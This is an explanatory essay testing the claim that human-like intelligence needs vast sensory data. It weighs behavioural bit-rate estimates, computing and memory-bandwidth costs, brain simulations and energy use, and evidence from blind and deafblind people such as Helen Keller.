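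Their argument does make one alternative explanation, inheritance, more plausible. They calculate that the human genome could hold at most about 0.8 gigabytes of instructions for building the brain. The true amount must be far smaller, since most of the genome has other functions or none, but the limit is about ten times the 72 megabytes that a four-year-old would have taken in at the behavioural rate. If that total is anywhere near right, inheritance could account for much of what a small child can do.

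Much of the 10¹⁴ bytes is repetition, so that figure overstates what a child learns from seeing, while 72 megabytes probably understates it. The amount of data a child needs could be almost anywhere between the two. LeCun's figure shows how much visual data is available to a child, but not that a machine would need the same amount.

### Standing, walking and tripping

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He repeated the objection in a 2025 reply written with Andrew Pruszynski. But he called the original argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

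A person who trips has to move many joints within a fraction of a second, and the exact movements determine whether that person falls. Under Zheng and Meister's own rule, differences that affect the result of the task should count. Suppose staying upright requires setting each of 20 joints to one of 32 angles, ten times a second. Each setting carries 5 bits, so the total is 20 × 5 × 10, or 1,000 bits per second. The total would be lower because joints tend to move together, but it could still be well above ten bits per second.

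Zheng and Meister examined one example of continuous control, the turning force that a tethered fly produced as its surroundings rotated, and found a rate of only 0.62 bits per second. Twenty joints each controlled at that rate would need about 12 bits per second. But the measurement covered only one kind of movement, and they accept that a freely flying insect may reach a higher rate. Nobody seems to have measured the whole-body rate for a person walking over rough ground.

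The 2024 article also accounts for the signals that Sauerbrei describes. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast signals from millions of receptors and to millions of muscle fibres, from an "inner brain", which combines a few relevant bits with goals and memories to make decisions. They apply the figure of 10 bits per second to the inner brain and agree that the outer brain works at far higher rates. On that reading, Sauerbrei mostly objects to describing 10 bits per second as the speed of human behaviour as a whole.

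Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains the difference with the example of a skilled cube solver. The solver decides a few times a second which face to turn or which practised sequence to use. Each turn requires a secure grip, coordinated muscles and constant small corrections by touch, but these serve the same decision and do not count towards the 10 bits. Jiang argues that the spinal cord, the body and even the mechanics of the cube handle much of this complexity.

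Those corrections matter for a robot handling a real cube, though not for a program that only has to choose the next move. Brain-like intelligence includes this kind of physical control, so 10 bits per second greatly understates what a machine must do. Sauerbrei's objection still leaves a large gap between input and output. Even at 1,000 bits per second, behaviour would use only about one ten-thousandth of the lowest estimated data rate for a single optic nerve.

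### How large the stream really is

Premise 1, that the senses deliver a huge stream of data, is true. The stream is huge compared with the 10 bits per second of behaviour, but much less impressive compared with ordinary digital traffic. According to The New York Times, streaming high-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second, and a typical American home can download about 262 million. The lower estimate for an optic nerve is therefore about the same as two video streams, and even its maximum is less than half of what the home connection can carry. Only the cones, at up to 1.6 billion bits per second, clearly exceed that connection's capacity. The rate reaches hundreds of millions or billions of bits per second only at the receptors, before the retina has compressed the signal.

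The 10 bits per second does not imply that seeing takes little work. Finding out whether a name appears in a long book yields a single bit, but without an index somebody may have to read every page to get it. Similarly, AlexNet used 650,000 artificial neurons to extract 10 bits from a picture.

Zheng and Meister recommend devices for blind people that describe the surroundings aloud, because a few spoken words can convey what the user needs to know. Such a device may give its user only about 10 bits a second, but a computer still has to analyse the camera's pictures to select the words.

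## Whether digital hardware can process sensory streams in real time

The lower estimates of an optic nerve's data rate come to about two video streams, which a home internet connection can easily carry. Making sense of the data as it arrives is much harder. In 1988 the computer scientist David Waltz tried to work out when machines would be fast enough. For the speed of the brain, he used 10¹⁸ operations per second, an estimate from Jacob Schwartz, who wrote in the same issue of Daedalus.

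### Parity for 20 million dollars

Waltz started from the Connection Machine, which he thought was probably the fastest computer in the world. It had up to 65,536 small processors, which could all run the same program on different pieces of data. He expected parallel computing to be the cheaper way to gain speed. Doubling the power of a serial computer usually more than doubled its price, because faster chips needed new materials and elaborate cooling, whereas a parallel computer could be made more powerful by adding processors. For the same amount of computing, the Connection Machine already cost about a twentieth as much as a serial supercomputer.

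His forecast went like this:

- One Connection Machine processed about 3.6 × 10¹² bits per second, which Waltz put at about twenty million times short of the brain.
- It cost about $4 million. For $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the day, a buyer could have five of them, which would be four million times short.
- DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was aiming for a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next ten years.
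- If that pace continued, a $20 million machine would match the brain by 2012.

Schwartz counted arithmetic operations, but Waltz measured his machine in bits. The gap of twenty million makes sense if each operation handles about 64 bits, the usual size of a number in scientific computing. Yet Schwartz thought 8 bits might be enough for the long-term strength of a synapse. With 8-bit operations, the gap would have been eight times smaller, and at Waltz's pace the machine would have arrived three years earlier.

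Computers improved more slowly than this forecast, which implied that $20 million would buy about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by 1998. Moravec wrote in *When will computer hardware* that the most powerful experimental supercomputers of that year cost tens of millions of dollars and did a few million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). That is a few trillion instructions per second, roughly a hundredth of the forecast speed.

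In 2020, when a V100 cost $10,000, $20 million would have bought 2,000 of them, with a combined speed of 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. That is a fifth of Schwartz's figure, and the cards reach it only in calculations that multiply 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, two generations later, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and sold for roughly $30,000 in 2023. At that price, $20 million bought about 670 cards and 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the rate that Waltz expected for 2012 arrived about eleven years late. The $20 million doesn't include the computers and network that connect the cards. With 64-bit numbers, the same cards would do less than a twentieth of 10¹⁸ operations per second.

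Waltz forecast the cost of memory separately. He put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, which would have cost about $20 trillion in 1988. The price of memory had been falling tenfold every five years, and if that continued, the same amount would cost $20 million by about 2017, or 50 cents a gigabyte. Computer memory has never been that cheap, although disks have, as Waltz expected. But 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes may be an overestimate. Schwartz allowed five bytes for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, including its momentary chemical state, which comes to only 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

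### Waiting for memory

A large supercomputer now exceeds Schwartz's estimate even with 64-bit numbers. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen with 22,680 nodes. Each node is a computer whose two processors have 608 cores in total, the units that carry out instructions. Each node also has 64 gigabytes of fast memory attached to the processors and 512 gigabytes of slower memory. The table compares the machine with the brain, using Schwartz's figures for each synapse.

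| | Operations per second | Memory, in bytes | Bytes moved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LineShine node | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ fast, 5.1 × 10¹¹ slower | 8 × 10¹² from fast memory |
| All of LineShine | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ fast, 1.2 × 10¹⁶ slower | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ from fast memory |
| Brain, on Schwartz's figures | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

LineShine has nearly three times the arithmetic capacity it would need, but only about a third of the memory bandwidth. This imbalance is typical of modern computers. Each second, a node can fetch a trillion 64-bit numbers from its fast memory and do 120 trillion operations, so it has to use each number about 120 times to keep its processors busy.

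Digital hardware can run some programs easily because they do a lot of arithmetic for each stored number they fetch. A network that detects edges, for example, can apply the same few numbers at every point of a picture. A language model is harder to run quickly because it typically has to go through all its stored numbers again for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes.

Suppose such a model has 50 billion one-byte numbers, which fit into one node's fast memory. Reading them all takes about 6 milliseconds and must be done for each token, so an answer of 100 tokens takes more than 0.6 seconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per number for each token, would take less than 0.1 seconds. If the model were processing video of a ball that stays in the air for 0.55 seconds, the ball would land before the model finished its answer.

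A company serving thousands of customers can avoid much of this waste by fetching each number once and using it for many customers' answers, but a robot has only its own stream to process. It can instead use a smaller model, produce fewer tokens for each decision or spread the model over several processors, each with its own memory. Spreading this model evenly over ten supercomputer nodes would cut the reading time to about 0.06 seconds, not counting the time they spend exchanging results, but a robot couldn't carry them.

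At one byte each, the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses (the lower of the usual estimates) would fill the fast memory of about 1,600 nodes. Each node can read its entire fast memory 125 times a second, so those nodes could read every synapse more often than the hundred times a second that Schwartz assumed. The bandwidth would be sufficient, but only if the program read the synapses in the order they were stored in memory.

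Neurons rarely fire in such a convenient order. When one fires, the program has to look up a few thousand synapses and update neurons scattered throughout memory, doing very little arithmetic for each. Feng and colleagues ran a model with 10¹⁴ synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. The program achieved 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 1 per cent of the nodes' theoretical maximum of 2.2 × 10¹⁸. A machine's advertised speed could therefore overstate its ability to imitate a brain by a factor of a hundred.

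### Eight cameras on a car

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and onboard computers process their sensory streams. A car with eight of the cameras from the earlier example, each recording a million pixels 30 times a second, would produce 1.9 billion bits of camera data per second. This is more than the cones of one eye can transmit, and nineteen times the capacity of an optic nerve.

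Existing hardware can handle the arithmetic. EfficientNet-B2, the image-recognition network that Carlsmith used, takes about 10⁹ operations to process one picture of 260 by 260 pixels. A million-pixel picture should take about fifteen times as many. Eight cameras produce 240 pictures a second, so processing them all at full resolution would take 3.6 × 10¹² operations per second. A single V100, a card first sold in 2017, could in theory do that with less than 4 per cent of its capacity.

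Besides recognising objects, the car has to judge distances, combine the views from its cameras, predict where people will walk and plan a route between them. Even if these other tasks took ten times as much computation as recognising the objects, they would need little more than a third of the card's capacity. Programs seldom reach a card's theoretical speed, so a designer might want two or three cards, which is still a small computer for a car.

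Driverless taxis cannot yet drive everywhere. Their operators limit them to areas they have prepared for, and remote staff help when a car gets stuck. The volume of data is probably not the reason for these limits. The cameras deliver the same number of pixels on a familiar street as on one where a police officer is directing traffic around a burst water main, so a computer overwhelmed by the data would fail on both streets.

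The unusual street might require more computation per pixel, because the car's software has to infer what the officer wants. A larger model might do this better, but memory bandwidth could then become a constraint. The task also requires knowledge of what the gestures mean and which traffic rules an officer can override, which faster hardware would not supply.

The same reasoning applies to humanoid robots. Many can walk and keep their balance using only onboard computers, but they struggle to handle unfamiliar objects, especially soft ones. A robot's cameras don't produce more data when it folds a towel than when it crosses a room. Touch may add some, since the robot has to detect when the cloth slips, but pressure sensors produce far less data than cameras. The difficulty is more likely to come from the robot's hands, or from what it has learned about cloth, than from the volume of sensory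 data.

Robots have less room for computers than cars do, so some developers divide the work between two models. A large model processes the scene and selects an action a few times a second, while a much smaller one adjusts the joints many times more often. This arrangement resembles Zheng and Meister's inner and outer brains. It also saves memory bandwidth, because the robot has to read the large model's weights only a few times a second. However, the robot may be slow to change what it is doing. If the large model selects an action five times a second, up to 200 milliseconds can pass before it starts processing a new event.

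Computation still limits what a general-purpose model can do with live video from a phone's camera. Some assistants take in only about one picture a second, which is often enough to identify a plant or explain how to repair a bicycle. A ball thrown at Cesqui and colleagues' volunteers could fly past between two pictures. Taking in 30 pictures a second would give the model 30 times as many tokens to process, and that extra computation and its price are part of the reason for the lower rate. But a small program made for the purpose can follow the ball on modest hardware, so the limitation comes from using a large, general model to examine every picture.

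### Sending less data to the processor

The retina and the brain discard most of what the eye registers, and engineers have found ways for machines to do the same.

One way to reduce the computation is to remove image tokens. Many vision models divide a picture into square patches, turn each patch into a token and compare every token with every other. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, in patches of 20 by 20, makes 2,500 tokens and 6.25 million comparisons. If the model drops four-fifths of the tokens, perhaps because they show only sky and road, 500 remain. The number of comparisons falls to 250,000, or one twenty-fifth, and the total work done on tokens individually falls to one-fifth.

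A program can also merge patches that look alike, or reuse its results for patches that have not changed since the previous picture. Like human attention, these methods can miss something important, because they select what to process in detail before the scene has been fully analysed. A distant cyclist may occupy just one of the 2,500 patches. If the program drops that patch along with the road around it, it saves some computation but makes a serious mistake. The method's overall accuracy can be misleading, because missing small objects barely lowers the score on a test made up mostly of large, central ones.

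Event cameras reduce the data at the source. An ordinary camera records every pixel at fixed intervals, but each pixel of an event camera works independently and sends a signal only when its brightness changes by a certain amount. The signal gives the pixel's position, the time and whether the brightness rose or fell. The camera therefore sends almost nothing while the scene is still, and it can report a sudden movement without waiting for the next picture.

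How much this saves depends on the scene. Suppose each event takes 40 bits and the camera has a million pixels. If 1 per cent of them change once in every thirtieth of a second, the camera sends 300,000 events, or 12 million bits, per second. An ordinary camera with 8-bit pixels would send 240 million bits per second at 30 frames per second. But if 20 per cent of the pixels change, the event camera sends just as much. This can happen when the camera moves past trees or patterned wallpaper, so an event camera mounted on a wall may save far more than one on a running robot. A stationary event camera also sends no signal about a parked car, so the computer has to remember that the car is there or get that information from an ordinary camera.

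Neuromorphic chips apply a similar idea to processing. Their electronic neurons stay mostly inactive until a spike arrives. The chips store the strength of each connection close to the circuit that uses it, which reduces traffic between memory and processor, as in the brain. The saving depends on most neurons being inactive. An ordinary graphics card is better suited to tasks that keep all the neurons busy, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, and programmers have far better tools for training networks on those cards.

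Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic computer completed in 2024, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 such machines, which together could draw 2 million watts, a hundred thousand times what the human brain uses. Copying some of the brain's design therefore does not by itself make a computer as efficient as the brain.

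### Simulating the neurons themselves

The computers on cars and robots do not imitate the brain neuron by neuron. Projects that do this need much larger computers. In November 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and colleagues in Japan presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They modeled each neuron as a tree of connected compartments, so that signals could interact on its branches. Feng and colleagues report that the simulation used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which has 158,976 in all (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

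Simpler neurons take much less computation to simulate. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated patches from 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex. They treated each neuron as a single point, without branches. Their model had almost as many synapses as the mouse cortex, but it ran on only 32 V100 GPUs and took about 15 seconds to simulate each second of activity.

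| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 9 million, with branches | 26 billion | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | About 32 times slower than life |
| Patches of macaque cortex | 4.1 million points | 24 billion | 32 V100 cards | About 15 times slower than life |
| Human brain, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion points | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes | Not stated |

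The macaque simulation ran slowly even though its hardware had enough arithmetic capacity. Golosio and colleagues estimate that a patch of cortex smaller than a square millimetre can produce a billion synaptic events (spikes arriving at synapses) per second, so 32 patches would produce 32 billion. The 32 cards can in theory do 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 100,000 per event, far more than a simple synapse requires. Golosio and colleagues identify the exchange of spikes between computers as the main bottleneck in large simulations of this type.

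The mouse simulation also allows a rough check on how much computation detailed neurons need. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that it sustained 7.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If that rate and the 32-fold slowdown describe the same run, each simulated second took 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 26 billion per neuron. This is close to the 20 billion that Carlsmith derived from Beniaguev and colleagues' network, although the two methods have little in common. At 26 billion operations per second each, 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, hundreds of times LineShine's theoretical speed.

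Feng and colleagues' human-scale model needs much less computation because it treats each neuron as a point. The main calculation took up to 2,930 seconds, but the researchers do not say how long a period of brain activity it simulated, so it is impossible to work out how far from real time it ran. If it ran thirty times slower than real time, for example, running it in real time would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, based on the program's actual speed. That is close to Schwartz's estimate.

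They had to solve two problems of moving and storing data. Messages between the machine's processes averaged only 357 bytes, while its network works best with messages of several thousand bytes. A spike in a brain takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, and their program uses this delay to collect messages and send them in larger groups. This and other improvements to communication made the whole application 59 to 262 per cent faster than with a more conventional method.

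To save memory, the program can use a method like Izhikevich's and recreate each synapse from a random-number formula whenever a spike arrives, instead of storing it. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of its original level. But recreating synapses works only if they follow a statistical recipe and never change. A brain that learns changes its synapses all the time, so the program would have to store those changes.

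More hardware makes these simulations faster, up to a point. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of nodes simulating the whole brain, from 4,608 to 18,432, the simulation kept 94 per cent of the ideal gain and ran about 3.8 times faster. In a simulation of half the brain, an eightfold increase to the same number of nodes kept only 71 per cent, because the nodes finished their calculations before the messages arrived. Adding nodes to reach real time would eventually run into the same limit.

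The team behind the macaque simulation, Golosio and colleagues, ran their largest network on 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. It had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. To estimate the memory and time needed to build larger networks, they had four processes build their own small shares of the network, without simulating any activity. From this they projected that JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, could hold a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. The projection is evidence that the network would fit, but does not show how fast it would run. Some news reports have made the technology sound further along than this, including Futurism's *Computer Brain*, which reported that the team had shown that a network of that size could run on JUPITER.

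Even a simulation that ran in real time might not be able to see. The macaque model reproduces the resting activity of lightly anaesthetised monkeys, and Feng and colleagues used their model to compare resting activity in healthy and epileptic brains. The connections in both models are largely random within the limits set by anatomical data, so neither model includes what a particular animal has learned from seeing. Futurism quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex as saying that "we can't actually build brains", and he distinguishes a simulation the size of a brain from a simulation of a brain. Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers behind the JUPITER projection, is more hopeful and expects large networks to do things that small ones cannot.

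Researchers use these brain simulations to study diseases and how brain activity arises, which may require reproducing the timing of each spike. A car's vision program has to detect cyclists, but it can use any method that works. The slowness of brain simulations is therefore poor evidence that a machine cannot do what brains do.

### Twenty watts

Fugaku draws about 30 million watts at full load. At 32 seconds of computing for each second of activity, the mouse simulation would have used nearly a billion joules per simulated second, more than an average American home's electricity for a week. A human brain uses 20 joules per second. The comparison is unfair because Fugaku was calculating voltages on the branches of millions of neurons, which a mouse doesn't need to do to find food.

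A fairer comparison gives the brain and the machine the same task, such as recognising objects in ten pictures a second. Carlsmith assumes that human-level performance would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 and that the task occupies 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. On those assumptions, the machine would need 10¹² operations per second. A V100 draws about 300 watts to perform 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the task would use about 3 watts. In the brain, which runs on 20 watts, it would use 0.002 to 0.02 watts.

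On these figures the machine uses 150 to 1,500 times as much energy as the brain for this task. Both of Carlsmith's assumptions are guesses, and a card that reached only a third of its theoretical speed would use about 9 watts. Even that is no more than an LED light bulb uses, so the machine would still be cheap to run despite its inefficiency.

Whether a less efficient machine uses too much energy depends on where the energy comes from. Suppose a complete system needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Carlsmith considered more likely than not to be enough. One H100 can do about that many on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 10 cents an hour. An electric car needs roughly 15,000 watts at motorway speed, so running an H100 on board would add about 5 per cent to its consumption.

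Memory could make the system much more expensive. Moravec allowed 10¹⁴ bytes for the brain's synapses, and an H100 holds 80 billion bytes. Keeping everything in fast memory would therefore take 1,250 cards, which would cost nearly $40 million. They would draw up to 875,000 watts, or about $130 worth of electricity an hour. That would be too expensive for most jobs that people do. A designer could save a lot of money by keeping rarely used knowledge in slower memory, but only if the system did not have to read all of it for every decision.

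Energy is a stricter limit for a walking robot. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery would run one H100 for less than three hours, even if the robot never moved. Chips designed for robots use less power but are slower. The robot could also leave its heaviest computing to machines in a building and exchange data with them by radio, much as Turing imagined in 1948. A round trip of 30 milliseconds would be short compared with the 114 milliseconds that people in Brenner and colleagues' experiment needed to change the path of a finger. But the robot would still need enough computing on board to stay upright when the connection failed.

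## What people who cannot see or hear show

A child born blind grows up without the largest source of human sensory data. If general intelligence depends on the volume of sensory data, blindness should do lasting harm to the child's reasoning and learning.

### Learning to talk without seeing

Sighted toddlers can work out what a word means by following a parent's gaze to an object. Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms to a Blind Child*, studied three blind children, who could not do this, from about 18 months old to age five. The children often did not know what was happening around them, and conversations confused them badly. Yet after a mild initial delay, their speech developed normally. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, their vocabulary and grammar were as complex as those of sighted children by age three.

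*Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* reports that later studies have weakened the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth's view that blind people use visual words without understanding them and that this seriously harms their thinking. Landau and Gleitman tested the idea on a blind three-year-old and four blindfolded sighted children. When the experimenters told the children to look at a table, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands all over it. When they told her to touch the table but not look at it, she only banged on it.

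She also knew that other people look in a different way from her. To stop her mother from seeing an object, she put her body between them. When told to let her mother see the back of her trousers, she turned her back to her mother.

Landau and Gleitman searched 15 hours of video for clues to how she had learned this. Her mother tended to say "look" and "see" when an object was within the girl's reach, but she used most other common verbs then too. Grammar narrowed down the meaning. People say "let's see if Granny's home" but never "let's put if Granny's home", so a child who notices the pattern can infer that seeing is a way of finding things out.

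*The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) reports less encouraging results from a larger sample of 40 blind children, aged 7 to 57 months. Parents used a checklist to mark the words their child said. The blind children were on average about seven months behind the median for sighted children. Individuals ranged from 11 months ahead to more than three and a half years behind, and about a fifth were ahead. The delay grew by about two weeks with each month of age, so the children showed no sign of catching up. But the norms for the checklist stop at 30 months, which makes the delays of the older children harder to measure.

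Blind and sighted children with equally large vocabularies used a similar mix of nouns, verbs and topics, though blind children were less likely to say words for things that people can perceive only by sight. Campbell and colleagues do not know when or how blind children catch up, but they note that blind adults match sighted adults on many language tasks and are faster on some.

Blind children also take longer to learn to share attention with another person and, when they are older, to pass tests of what other people see or believe, according to the review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*. Some of these tests involve misleading appearances, so they may partly measure knowledge of how things look. Even so, vision evidently makes much early learning easier. But LeCun's argument requires a permanent limit, and these findings show only a delay.

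### How an elephant looks

Blind adults know a lot about things they have never seen. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into groups. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement between the blind and sighted groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for skin texture and only 0.35 for colour. Fifteen of the 20 blind people and 19 of the 20 sighted people judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos.

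The mistakes suggest that blind people infer some of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, which is a reasonable guess about a mammal. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. More blind than sighted people correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

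Colour is the easiest of these properties to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned mainly by remembering descriptions. Instead, they did worst. Kim and colleagues concluded that they mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. That works for feathers but not for colours, since swans, sheep and polar bears are all white. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, offered the alternative explanation that what sighted people say is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. If so, this is a small example of LeCun's point that people seldom state what everyone can see. But someone can lack a fact about appearance, such as that polar bears are white, and still be able to reason.

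Blind people also understand how colour works in general. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues asked blind and sighted people how likely two objects of the same kind are to have the same colour (*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, 2021). Both groups agreed that two lemons or two stop signs probably match and that two cars may well not, and they reasoned similarly about invented objects. Marina Bedny, who led the research, said that conversation conveys this deeper understanding better than it conveys arbitrary facts about colour (National Eye Institute, *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, 2021).

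Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked people to guess how many colours manufactured objects have. Blind individuals' guesses correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for sighted individuals. Both groups gave fairy-tale books more colours than instruction manuals. One blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant recalled the books at home.

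### Beyond appearances

Blind people should do worst on questions about appearance, so their answers reveal little about how well they reason in general. They may be better than sighted people at understanding sentences with difficult grammar, according to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*. The blind adults in the animal study had an average of 15.5 years of education, or more than three years beyond high school in the United States. They were attending a convention of the National Federation of the Blind, so they may have been unusually well educated.

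School results for blind people as a whole would be a poor test of premise 4, because they also depend on whether pupils can get books in Braille, how well their teachers know Braille, and what other disabilities the pupils have. Many visually impaired adults could see while they were at school.

The best achievements are more informative, because one person can disprove a claim about what nobody can do. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox when he was about a year old. In 1711 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, the post Isaac Newton had held, and his lectures included optics.

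### Laura Bridgman and Helen Keller

Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, lost her sight and hearing to scarlet fever at about the age of two, along with most of her smell and taste. At seven she entered a school for blind people in Boston, where its director, Samuel Gridley Howe, taught her language through touch:

1. He stuck labels with raised letters on everyday objects, such as a key and a spoon, and let her feel each object with its label.
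2. He gave her loose labels, which she learned to place on the right objects.
3. He cut the words into separate letters, and she learned to put them together again.
4. Once she had grasped that she could use words to tell other people what was in her mind, her teachers taught her to spell with her fingers in another person's hand.

Bridgman learned to read, write and do arithmetic, and studied subjects such as geography. She lived at the school for most of her life.

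Helen Keller, born in 1880, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. By age six she had invented dozens of signs for communicating with her family. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, then spent about a month finger-spelling words into her hand, and Keller copied them without realising that they were names. When Sullivan held one of her hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other, Keller understood that the word named what she was feeling. She went on to learn several languages, graduated with honours from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote more than a dozen books.

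Keller received far less language than a large language model does in training. If other people's fingers and raised print had supplied her with five letters a second for eight hours every day, from Sullivan's arrival in 1887 until her graduation, she would have received about 900 million letters, or 0.9 gigabytes. Even with these generous assumptions, the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a large language model, on the 2024 estimate, is more than 20,000 times as much. Keller could also use her body to explore what the words described, so the comparison does not show how much text a machine without a body would need.

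Helen Keller is a weaker counterexample to LeCun than she seems, because she could see and hear until she fell ill at nineteen months, 40 per cent of the way to her fourth birthday. At the rate LeCun assumes, her optic nerves had by then delivered up to 4.5 × 10¹³ bytes, though probably less, since babies sleep a lot. She had also begun to speak, and later recalled that she had kept a version of the word "water". Bridgman had about two years of sight and hearing. Both women show that people can acquire language and an education without seeing or hearing during their school years, but their earlier sight and hearing may still have mattered.

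Studies of groups show more mixed results. In *Awakening to life*, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov reported that the deafblind children he followed over long periods shared a common pattern of development, but no two progressed at the same rate or to the same level, partly because only some received training. Four deafblind students from the Soviet programme graduated in psychology from Moscow State University in 1977. At least one of them, Alexander Suvorov, could hear until he was about nine, so he learned to speak in the usual way.

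*Language and communication development in preschool children with visual impairment* reviews research on children with Usher and CHARGE syndromes, two genetic conditions that can affect both sight and hearing. Difficulties with vision, hearing and movement compounded one another's effects on language and thinking, as one would expect if each sense makes up for gaps in the others. But CHARGE syndrome can also affect the brain directly, so these effects may not all come from missing sensory data.

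### What the visual cortex does instead

Vision takes up a large part of the human cortex, but in people born blind, the brain uses that tissue for other tasks. Their ability to reason well without seeing therefore does not show that a machine that only reasons could do without that share of the brain's computing power.

Much of the cortex that normally processes vision is in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that in people born blind, this region responds to language and to tasks that require mental control. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind synchronize* compared 17 people who had lost their sight early, most of them at birth, with 16 sighted people, and found that activity in this region follows the rhythm of speech. The region can become essential to its new functions. In one well-known case,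 a woman blind from birth lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged both occipital lobes, although she could still feel the dots.

The extra tissue might explain why blind people are good at understanding difficult sentences, or they might just have more practice at relying on words alone. Either way, their ability does not show that a smaller brain would be enough, because they have as much brain as anyone else and use it.

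Sighted people are better evidence of whether reasoning requires the occipital lobes. Their occipital lobes process vision, and they talk and reason mostly with other regions. Adults who go blind from damage to both occipital lobes can often still talk and reason. The occipital lobes therefore seem unnecessary for carrying out ordinary reasoning, although these adults learned to reason while their brains were intact.

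Leaving out vision would reduce the computing power needed only modestly compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. If vision used half of the brain's computing power, leaving it out would halve the total, but estimates of that total range from 10¹³ to more than 10²¹ operations per second.

### Can touch take the place of vision?

Brodsky reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that LeCun has qualified his comparison of a child and a language model with the words "and for blind children, it's touch". If touch delivered as much data as vision, blind children's success would not count against the argument from volume.

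Touch and hearing deliver much less data than sight. Roughly 230,000 nerve fibres carry signals of light touch, pressure and vibration from an adult's skin, and about 30,000 fibres leave each ear. The table applies LeCun's rate for the optic nerve, one byte per fibre per second, to 16,000 waking hours.

| Source | Nerve fibres | Bytes by the age of four |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes | 2,000,000 | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
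| Touch, all of the skin | 230,000 | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| Touch, palms and fingers only | 34,000 | 2 × 10¹² |
| Both ears | 60,000 | 3.5 × 10¹² |

On this count, touch supplies about a ninth as much data as vision, and the hands, which do most of the exploring, supply about a sixtieth. The rate per fibre may differ between the senses, and muscles and joints send signals too, but sighted children also get signals from their skin, muscles and joints. A blind child may use touch more skilfully but does not grow two million extra nerve fibres to replace the missing ones. From touch and hearing together, a blind child receives about an eighth of the data that a sighted child gets from touch, hearing and vision.

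A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues even more strongly against the importance of data volume. The commenter guesses, without having checked, that more than 99 per cent of sensory data is visual (the fibre count above gives 87 per cent), and argues that blind and deafblind people are nevertheless about as capable as anyone else except where the missing data is directly relevant. The claim about deafblind people is too sweeping, given how much they vary. But the argument holds up well for blind people, who lack most of the data without losing most of their intelligence.

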